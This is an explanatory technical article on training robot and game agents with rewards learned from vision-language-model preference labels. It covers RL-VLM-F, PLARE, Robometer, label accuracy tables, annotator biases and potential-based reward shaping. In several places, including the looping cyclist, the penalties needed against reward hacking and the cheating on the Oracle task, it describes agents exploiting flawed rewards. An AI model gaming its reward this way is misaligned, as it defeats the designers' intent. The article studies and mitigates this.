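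The setup made the tasks easier. The gripper started close to the object, the camera pointed at it, and the simulator made the robot transparent so that the robot couldn't block the view. The agents also received exact positions as input, and only the reward model worked from images. The experiments show that an image can replace a caption for the annotator, but they don't test an agent that has only a camera.

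### Reruns and extensions

The original paper plots its results without giving most of the values, but later papers that reran the method report some figures of their own. Katkuri and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer annotator, and stopped training after 100,000 steps. Agents trained with RL-VLM-F opened a drawer in 92% of trials, closed a door in 39% and pressed a button in 28%. Agents trained on ground-truth feedback reached 86%, 100% and 88%. The newer annotator didn't make the method reliable, although the runs were short and used only 728 pairs each.

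*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* applied the approach to real-world data and fixed recordings in 2024. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the form of the reward, because a single score per image can't describe some tasks. In one example, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Each position is better than the one before it, but a full lap brings the agent back to where it started, so the scores can't keep rising all the way round. The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem with circular preferences.

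Chen and colleagues added a second network that compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier. It gives a reward of 1 for progress, −1 for a step backwards and 0 when it isn't sure. Both networks learn from the same labels, and the agent receives the average of the two rewards. On six control and robot tasks, this system and RL-VLM-F both reached a 100% success rate. They differed in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks:

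| Minecraft task | RL-VLM-F | With the second network | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each of three runs, with five episodes per checkpoint, so they are rough and probably overstate every method's performance. But the second network's advantage is consistent across the four tasks.

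### Training the policy without a reward model

A reward model adds a step where errors can enter. The annotator makes mistakes, the reward model learns some of them, and the agent then learns from the reward model. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed that step in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*. Their system, PLARE, trains the policy directly on the preference labels.

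PLARE starts from recordings of a robot attempting a task. It draws two short clips at random and shows the annotator, Gemini, the first, middle and last frame of each. The annotator picks the clip that better performs the task. Training then makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the rejected one. This method, contrastive preference learning, uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a different kind of score:

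$$P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{e^{S_{+}}}{e^{S_{+}} + e^{\lambda S_{-}}}, \qquad S = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *S*₊ and *S*₋ are the scores of the preferred and rejected clips, and α and λ are settings. A clip's score is high when the policy π would probably have taken the same actions. If λ is 1 and both clips score −2, the formula gives the preferred clip a probability of only 0.5, so training changes the policy. If the scores move to −1 and −3, the probability rises to 0.88. The policy replaces the reward model and learns from labelled examples without trial and error.

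Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on four MetaWorld tasks with 2,500 recorded episodes, about half of them successful, and 10,000 comparisons. The table gives success rates averaged over four runs:

| Method | Open drawer | Sweep cube | Slide plate | Open door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the recorded actions | 61.5% | 49.3% | 39.1% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| RL-VLM-F | 67.4% | 65.1% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
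| PLARE | 84.9% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Contrastive learning with correct labels | 87.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |

The comparison with RL-VLM-F somewhat favours PLARE because RL-VLM-F was designed for an agent that keeps practising, but here it had to learn from fixed recordings. Luu and colleagues also chose PLARE's dropout rate, which limits overfitting to wrong labels, separately for each task based on the results. With one rate for all four tasks, PLARE's average would be 68.7%, still higher than RL-VLM-F's.

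They also found that leaving out pairs the annotator called equal raised the success rate on every task, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. These gains are small compared with the spread between runs, but they are consistent with Tu and colleagues' finding that discarding inconsistent pairs works better than treating them as ties.

PLARE trained in 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for RL-VLM-F. It also had the highest success rate on two tasks with a real robot arm, lifting a banana and opening a drawer. These policies learned from 1,000 comparisons and 100 episodes in which a person steered the arm by keyboard. Each method had ten trials per task.

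Without a reward model, however, nothing can score behaviour that isn't in the recordings. A Motif agent could surpass the agents that supplied its data because the reward model scored whatever it tried next. PLARE's policy can only shift towards the better parts of the robot's recorded behaviour. For it to practise further, someone would have to collect and label new clips.

A designer can also use a reward model to train a second agent with a different network, or add it to an extrinsic reward in a weighted sum. PLARE's labels could be reused, but each new policy would need recordings that include suitable actions, which Motif doesn't need. Without a reward model, the designer also loses a way to inspect the annotator's preferences, such as ranking observations by score, so an odd preference in PLARE would show up only in how the policy acts.

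### One reward model for many robots

RL-VLM-F needs a new reward model for every task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a single reward model to estimate a robot's progress on any manipulation task from a video and a written instruction. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, and trains it on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

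Like earlier general reward models, Liang and colleagues' model learned progress from successful demonstrations. They assumed that progress rises steadily with time, so a frame halfway through a demonstration got a target of 0.5. This assumption doesn't hold for a failed attempt, in which the robot may nearly finish and then drop the object. Comparing attempts is easier, since a successful attempt is better than a failed one whatever happened in the middle. They therefore trained the model jointly to estimate progress in one video and to identify which of two videos better follows the instruction.

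The answers to these comparisons don't come from a language model's opinions. Liang and colleagues derive them from what they already know about the recordings:

- For two attempts at the same task, the expert demonstration beats the failure, or the attempt with the higher recorded progress wins.
- For two recordings of different tasks, the one that matches the instruction wins.
- For a recording and an altered copy in which part of the video runs backwards, the original wins.

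Robometer therefore closely resembles Motif in its training signal but not in its source of knowledge. Its labels can't contain an annotator's misreading of an image, although they can repeat an error in the dataset's records. They also concern only how well the robot did the task, whereas a designer can change what Motif's annotator prefers by editing the prompt. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer doesn't predict whether a situation is unsafe, and they suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

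The researchers collected 976 new recordings at three universities to test how well Robometer's scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. Robometer reached 0.64, and the best earlier model, RoboReward, reached 0.50. Without ties, those values would mean ordering about 82% and 75% of pairs correctly. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so much of its advantage comes from its larger dataset.

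The comparisons made a large difference. A version trained only to estimate progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons without any failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

The reward also worked for training a robot. Liang and colleagues started with π₀, an existing robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time on a one-stage task. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which taught the robot to repeat the mistake. People still had to reset the scene between attempts.

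### What an image shows and what it hides

An image includes details that nobody thought to put in a caption, such as the creases in a cloth, but it can lack information that a caption would supply. NetHack's message "You hear someone counting money." reports something that isn't on the screen. A camera can't measure force, so a gripper that holds a handle firmly may look the same as one that only touches it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may miss failures of this kind until the effects become visible.

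A single image also contains no history, so some image-based systems use several frames or add an earlier image.

When images replace captions, the designer still influences what the annotator learns about a scene. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions before their experiments worked, because the vision-language models were sensitive to the view and struggled with grasping. Choosing the camera position and hiding the robot partly determine what information the annotator gets, as writing a caption does in other methods. This usually takes less work than captioning, since the designer can use one camera position for every observation.

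### The cost of a comparison

PLARE's 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each, with six images per comparison. In the Motif experiments, the largest Llama 2 model took about 2.6 seconds of GPU time to compare two captions. ONI's smaller and newer model labelled around 12 captions a second. The hardware differed, so these figures don't show how much time the images added, but the choice of model clearly affects speed a great deal.

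RL-VLM-F queries the vision-language model twice for every pair, so its limit of 20,000 pairs allows up to 40,000 queries per task. The second query may be unnecessary with newer models. When Katkuri and colleagues asked for the label in one query, the agents succeeded in 89%, 39% and 38% of trials on the drawer, door and button tasks, about the same as RL-VLM-F given the spread between runs.

Captions have a clearer advantage when the same caption appears repeatedly, because ONI can reuse its label, while each new pair of images needs a new query. Image labels also tend to be specific to one goal. Motif used far more comparisons than RL-VLM-F, but it used one set of labels for several tasks.

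### How often the labels are right

Wang and colleagues checked Gemini Pro's and GPT-4V's labels against the environments' own rewards. The models were right more often than wrong on every task, and their accuracy generally rose as the two images differed more in progress towards the goal. Wang and colleagues published this result as a chart, but three later papers give numbers.

Chen and colleagues tested several annotators on 100 pairs for each of ten tasks. Luu and colleagues checked the labels that PLARE used. Müller and Kudenko (2026) use image preferences only as a shaping term in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, and they tested two models small enough to run on one graphics card. Guessing would be right about half the time.

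| Annotator | Tasks | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chen and colleagues' ten tasks | 70% to 91% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | The same ten tasks | 60% to 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | The same ten tasks | 50% to 76% |
| Gemma 3 12B | The same ten tasks | 50% to 54% |
| Gemini, with three frames per clip | PLARE's four MetaWorld tasks | 69% to 81% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Three tasks in a simulated kitchen | 60% to 75% |
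| Ovis2 16B | Four MetaWorld tasks | 48% to 59% |

Three of these tests include MetaWorld's drawer-opening task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 84% of the time on it, PLARE's Gemini 70% and Ovis2 48%. The differences aren't entirely due to the models, because the papers used different images and chose their pairs differently. Ovis2 also picked the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on each of its four tasks, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

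It is harder to say whether captions produce better labels. Tu and colleagues' annotator, which compared text descriptions of a robot's movements, agreed with the task's reward between 58% and 72% of the time. That range falls within the range for images, and none of the main experiments in these papers compares how well the same annotator judges images and captions of the same moments.

A designer can at least measure an annotator's accuracy before training an agent. Chen and colleagues' test needs only 100 pairs per task. On a real robot, where no simulator can supply the correct answers, a person could. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate labeling 100 pairs would take less than ten minutes.

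## Wrong labels and a way to limit their harm

In the tests on images, annotators were right between about half and nine-tenths of the time, so a reward model has to learn from many wrong labels. The harm depends on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

If an annotator prefers the better of two messages 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, the scores that best fit a large number of its labels differ by about ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of the better message. The mistakes shrink this gap but don't reverse it, although a handful of labels might give the wrong order.

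Suppose two messages report equally good events, but the annotator picks the longer one 80% of the time. The best-fitting gap is again 1.39, here in favour of the longer message, when it should be zero. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this error.

Klissarov and colleagues noticed this second kind of mistake in Llama 2, which tended to prefer longer messages. They warn that this may make Motif's reward worse, but they don't measure the effect. The bias may arise because longer messages have more room to mention something promising, such as a staircase or treasure. But length can't explain every odd preference. The 12-character message "It's a wall." is among the highest-scoring, while a long reprimand is among the lowest.

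Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, measured how far averaging helps. Four language models ranked pairs of states in small grid worlds where the correct order is known, and a reward model then learned from each model's labels. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy of the labels and the second is the accuracy of the reward model:

| Annotator | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
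|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The reward model was more accurate than the labels it was trained on in nine of the twelve cases and equally accurate in the other three. Many of the labeling mistakes must therefore have cancelled out, although many remained with the two weaker annotators.

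An annotator's bias can also cancel out if it is unrelated to the content of the observations. For example, Ovis2 strongly favours the second image, but Müller and Kudenko's program draws pairs at random, so any given image is second about as often as it is first and the bias favours no particular image. The reward model's useful signal comes from the cases where Ovis2 chose the first image despite this bias.

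Always choosing the second image would be right about half the time, so the published counts also give a rough estimate of how often Ovis2 was right when it chose the first image. It was right about nine times in ten on the window task, three times in four on the button task, slightly less than half the time on the door task, and only about a third of the time on the drawer task. The four tasks differ more than their overall accuracies suggest. For the drawer, the preference left after averaging is mostly in the wrong direction.

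### The cost of an overrated observation

If the agent receives the score itself at every step, it can return to an overrated observation and collect the reward again. An underrated observation does less harm because the agent just has less reason to go there.

Overrated messages easily pass Motif's threshold, which also discards information about bad events. The episodic count helps by limiting the reward the agent can get from repeating the same text. But NetHack sometimes reports several events in one message, such as "You hit it. You are beginning to feel hungry." These combined messages are longer and are probably repeated word for word less often, so a bias towards length may inflate the rewards that the count reduces least.

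### Rewarding the change in score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a way of adding rewards that makes going back and forth worthless. Each state *s* gets a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how good the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the extrinsic reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

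This is potential-based shaping. The score from a reward model trained on preferences can serve as Φ. The agent is then rewarded for moving to a higher-scoring state and penalized for moving to a lower-scoring one.

Take two neighbouring squares, A and B, with scores of 0.5 and 2. The score for B is a mistake, because B is only a dead end. With γ = 1, an agent that walks back and forth receives:

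| Move | Reward if the score is paid directly | Reward from shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| B to A | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| One round trip | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100 round trips | 250 | 0 |

If the reward model scored B at 20 instead, a round trip would earn 20.5 from the direct score. Shaping would give 19.5 on the way there and −19.5 on the way back, so its total would still be zero.

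The same cancellation happens along any path. Each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over *T* steps the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With γ below 1, the first term on the right approaches zero as *T* grows. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions cannot change it.

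Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a case from 1998 in which a designer needed this. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward, one step forward and one back give a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back carries a penalty of 3, and the total is −2, the same as with no bonus.

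### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping with any potential, however bad, leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every environment.

The guarantee holds only if the discount factor in *F* is the one the agent uses. If γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward, and that state's potential must be zero. Müller and Kudenko add that whenever episodes can end, the potential of every terminal state must be zero. Otherwise γᵀΦ(*s*_T) remains in the return, which gives the agent a reason to finish in an overrated state. They also cite a proof that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a system can keep updating the reward model while the agent learns.

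The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the best policy, but not that the agent finds it quickly, or at all. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best possible value function. The best action in each state then has a value of zero and any worse action a negative one, so the agent can tell them apart almost immediately. The four-domain study found that scores learned from preferences correlate with value functions, which makes them reasonable candidates for potentials. A bad potential penalises the agent for moving in the right direction, and the agent may run out of training time before it discovers the extrinsic reward.

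### Score differences without the discount

Müller and Kudenko write that Lin and colleagues had earlier used score differences with language-model labels. In that work, the annotator reads text descriptions of two consecutive states and judges whether moving from the first to the second is good. The agent's reward is the new state's score minus the old state's score.

The reward is meant to be close to zero wherever the annotator is unsure. If the annotator's answers to the same question split evenly, the two states get equal scores, as they would in Motif. Motif's agent may still collect a positive reward for both states, but when the reward is the difference between their scores, equal scores give no reward.

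This argument covers only inconsistent answers. An annotator that always prefers the longer description is consistent, so the method treats its bias as a confident judgement.

The reward also leaves out the discount factor, and a rearrangement shows why that matters. Writing *r* for the learned score,

$$r(s') - r(s) = \big[\gamma\,r(s') - r(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,r(s')$$

The bracket is true potential-based shaping. The last term is the plain score with a small weight, 1% if γ is 0.99. In the example with squares A and B, each round trip now earns a discounted 1.5 − 0.99 × 1.5 = 0.015 instead of nothing. This incentive to loop is tiny, but the theorem no longer applies, and Müller and Kudenko note that the method can therefore settle on a worse policy. However, Lin and colleagues' agents receive no extrinsic reward, so they need something besides shaping to learn from, and the extra term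 provides it.

Lin and colleagues compared their difference reward with the direct score on three grid worlds and three simulated control tasks. In the grid worlds, with labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, agents trained on the difference reward learned fastest and ended with the highest returns. With labels from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, neither reward worked when the grid world had a locked door. On the control tasks, using the difference reward instead of the direct score had little effect. Both rewards needed a small per-step or similar penalty to prevent reward hacking, although the difference reward was much less sensitive to the penalty's size.

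The direct score did better in some cases with the weaker annotators. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling, and the prompt was to compare its speed at two moments. Lin and colleagues suspect that the weaker models favoured faster movement instead of simply forward movement. If so, the error was systematic, and taking differences didn't remove it.

They also tested repeated queries by adding random errors to correct rankings in the grid world with two locked doors. When only 60% of the labels were correct, the agent's return was about zero with one query per pair and close to the best possible with ten. This fits the arithmetic. If ten independent answers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. But the artificial errors were independent by design, and a real annotator may repeat the same mistake all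 ten times.

In a more realistic test, Mixtral answered each question five times. The difference reward trained on these answers beat both the direct score and the single-query versions in all four environments. At least some of Mixtral's mistakes were therefore inconsistent enough to average out.

### A potential learned from images

Müller and Kudenko kept the discount factor and the extrinsic reward, so the theorem applies. Their system follows RL-VLM-F's cycle of acting, comparing images and retraining the reward model, but uses the result as a potential:

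$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal} \\ \dfrac{0.9}{1 + e^{-r(s)}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9. The task gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position, so even the largest potential is smaller than the reward for succeeding.

After 10,000 steps of exploration without labels, the annotator compares 20 pairs of images every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 pairs in a run of a million steps. Müller and Kudenko tested the system on four MetaWorld tasks and three in a simulated kitchen, with five runs each. They compared it with the sparse reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, and RL-VLM-F's score added directly to the sparse reward. They measured only the discounted return from the sparse reward, so the annotator's rewards did not count in the comparison.

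| Task | Correct labels | Score added directly | Score used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | Interfered with learning | Better than the sparse reward and the dense one |
| Open a window | 55% | About as good as shaping | Better than the sparse reward |
| Open a microwave | 75% | About as good as shaping | Better than the sparse reward |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | Interfered with learning | Better than the sparse reward |
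| Flip a light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning | Better than the sparse reward |
| Open a drawer | 48% | Worse than the sparse reward | Slightly better than the sparse reward |
| Open a door | 49% | Worse than the sparse reward | Slightly better than the sparse reward |

With the sparse reward alone, a run that happened to reach the goal learned quickly, but many runs never reached it. Shaping made early success more common. On the button and window tasks, all runs with shaping approached the best policy within 200,000 steps. Learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen, where the robot's movements are more complex.

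Label accuracy doesn't predict when the direct score causes problems. The direct score interfered with turning on the burner, where 70% of labels were correct, but worked on the window task, where 55% were. The kind of mistake may matter more than the number, although the accuracies come from a separate set of images and the two environments used different annotators. The comparison also disadvantages RL-VLM-F, which originally used larger models and a second query to extract each label.

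### Deliberately wrong labels

To test sensitivity to errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the annotator on the door task with a program that knew the correct answers and flipped a chosen share of them. They ran 20 agents at each level of accuracy, from 100% to 0%.

Agents learned faster when labels were more accurate, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. When fewer than half of the labels were correct, shaping steered the robot away from the goal, and early in training agents did worse than with the sparse reward, though they recovered later. Even with every label wrong, agents learned the task and eventually outperformed those trained on the sparse reward alone.

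The levels between 50% and 100% test only random errors, which a reward model can average out, so they are a weak test of what happens when an annotator has a consistent bias. The 0% level is stricter because its errors are completely systematic. The learned ranking is reversed, yet the agent still learned to open the door, as the theorem suggests it should.

It is less obvious why wrong labels would help. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even shaping that points in the wrong direction makes the agent explore more. The sign of the potential may also contribute. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of 0.45 loses 0.0045 reward at every step. An untrained network predicts values near zero, so what the agent has already tried tends to look worse than what it hasn't.

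Labeling five pairs per round gave the worst results on all four MetaWorld tasks, but labeling 10, 20 or 40 worked about equally well. A loss function designed for noisy labels made no difference, perhaps because most of Ovis2's errors came from its bias toward the second image.

### Where shaping can't help

Shaping works well when scores measure lasting conditions, such as how far a drawer is open, but Motif scores messages about events. "The door opens." appears for one step, and the message line is usually empty on the next. If the message scores 1.5 and an empty line scores 0, shaping adds about 1.5 to the agent's reward when the door opens and subtracts about 1.5 one step later. To use shaping in NetHack, a designer would probably need to score something that persists, such as the hero's depth and experience level, which MaestroMotif already shows its annotator.

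The extrinsic reward must also be correct. In the Oracle task, the environment rewarded the agent for a hallucinated Oracle. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the environment's reward, so if cheating was the best policy before shaping, it remains the best.

Shaping also cannot help agents that have no extrinsic reward, such as MaestroMotif's skills. When shaping is the only reward, every policy has the same return, −Φ(*s*₀), so an agent meant to collect gold would get the same return by standing still.
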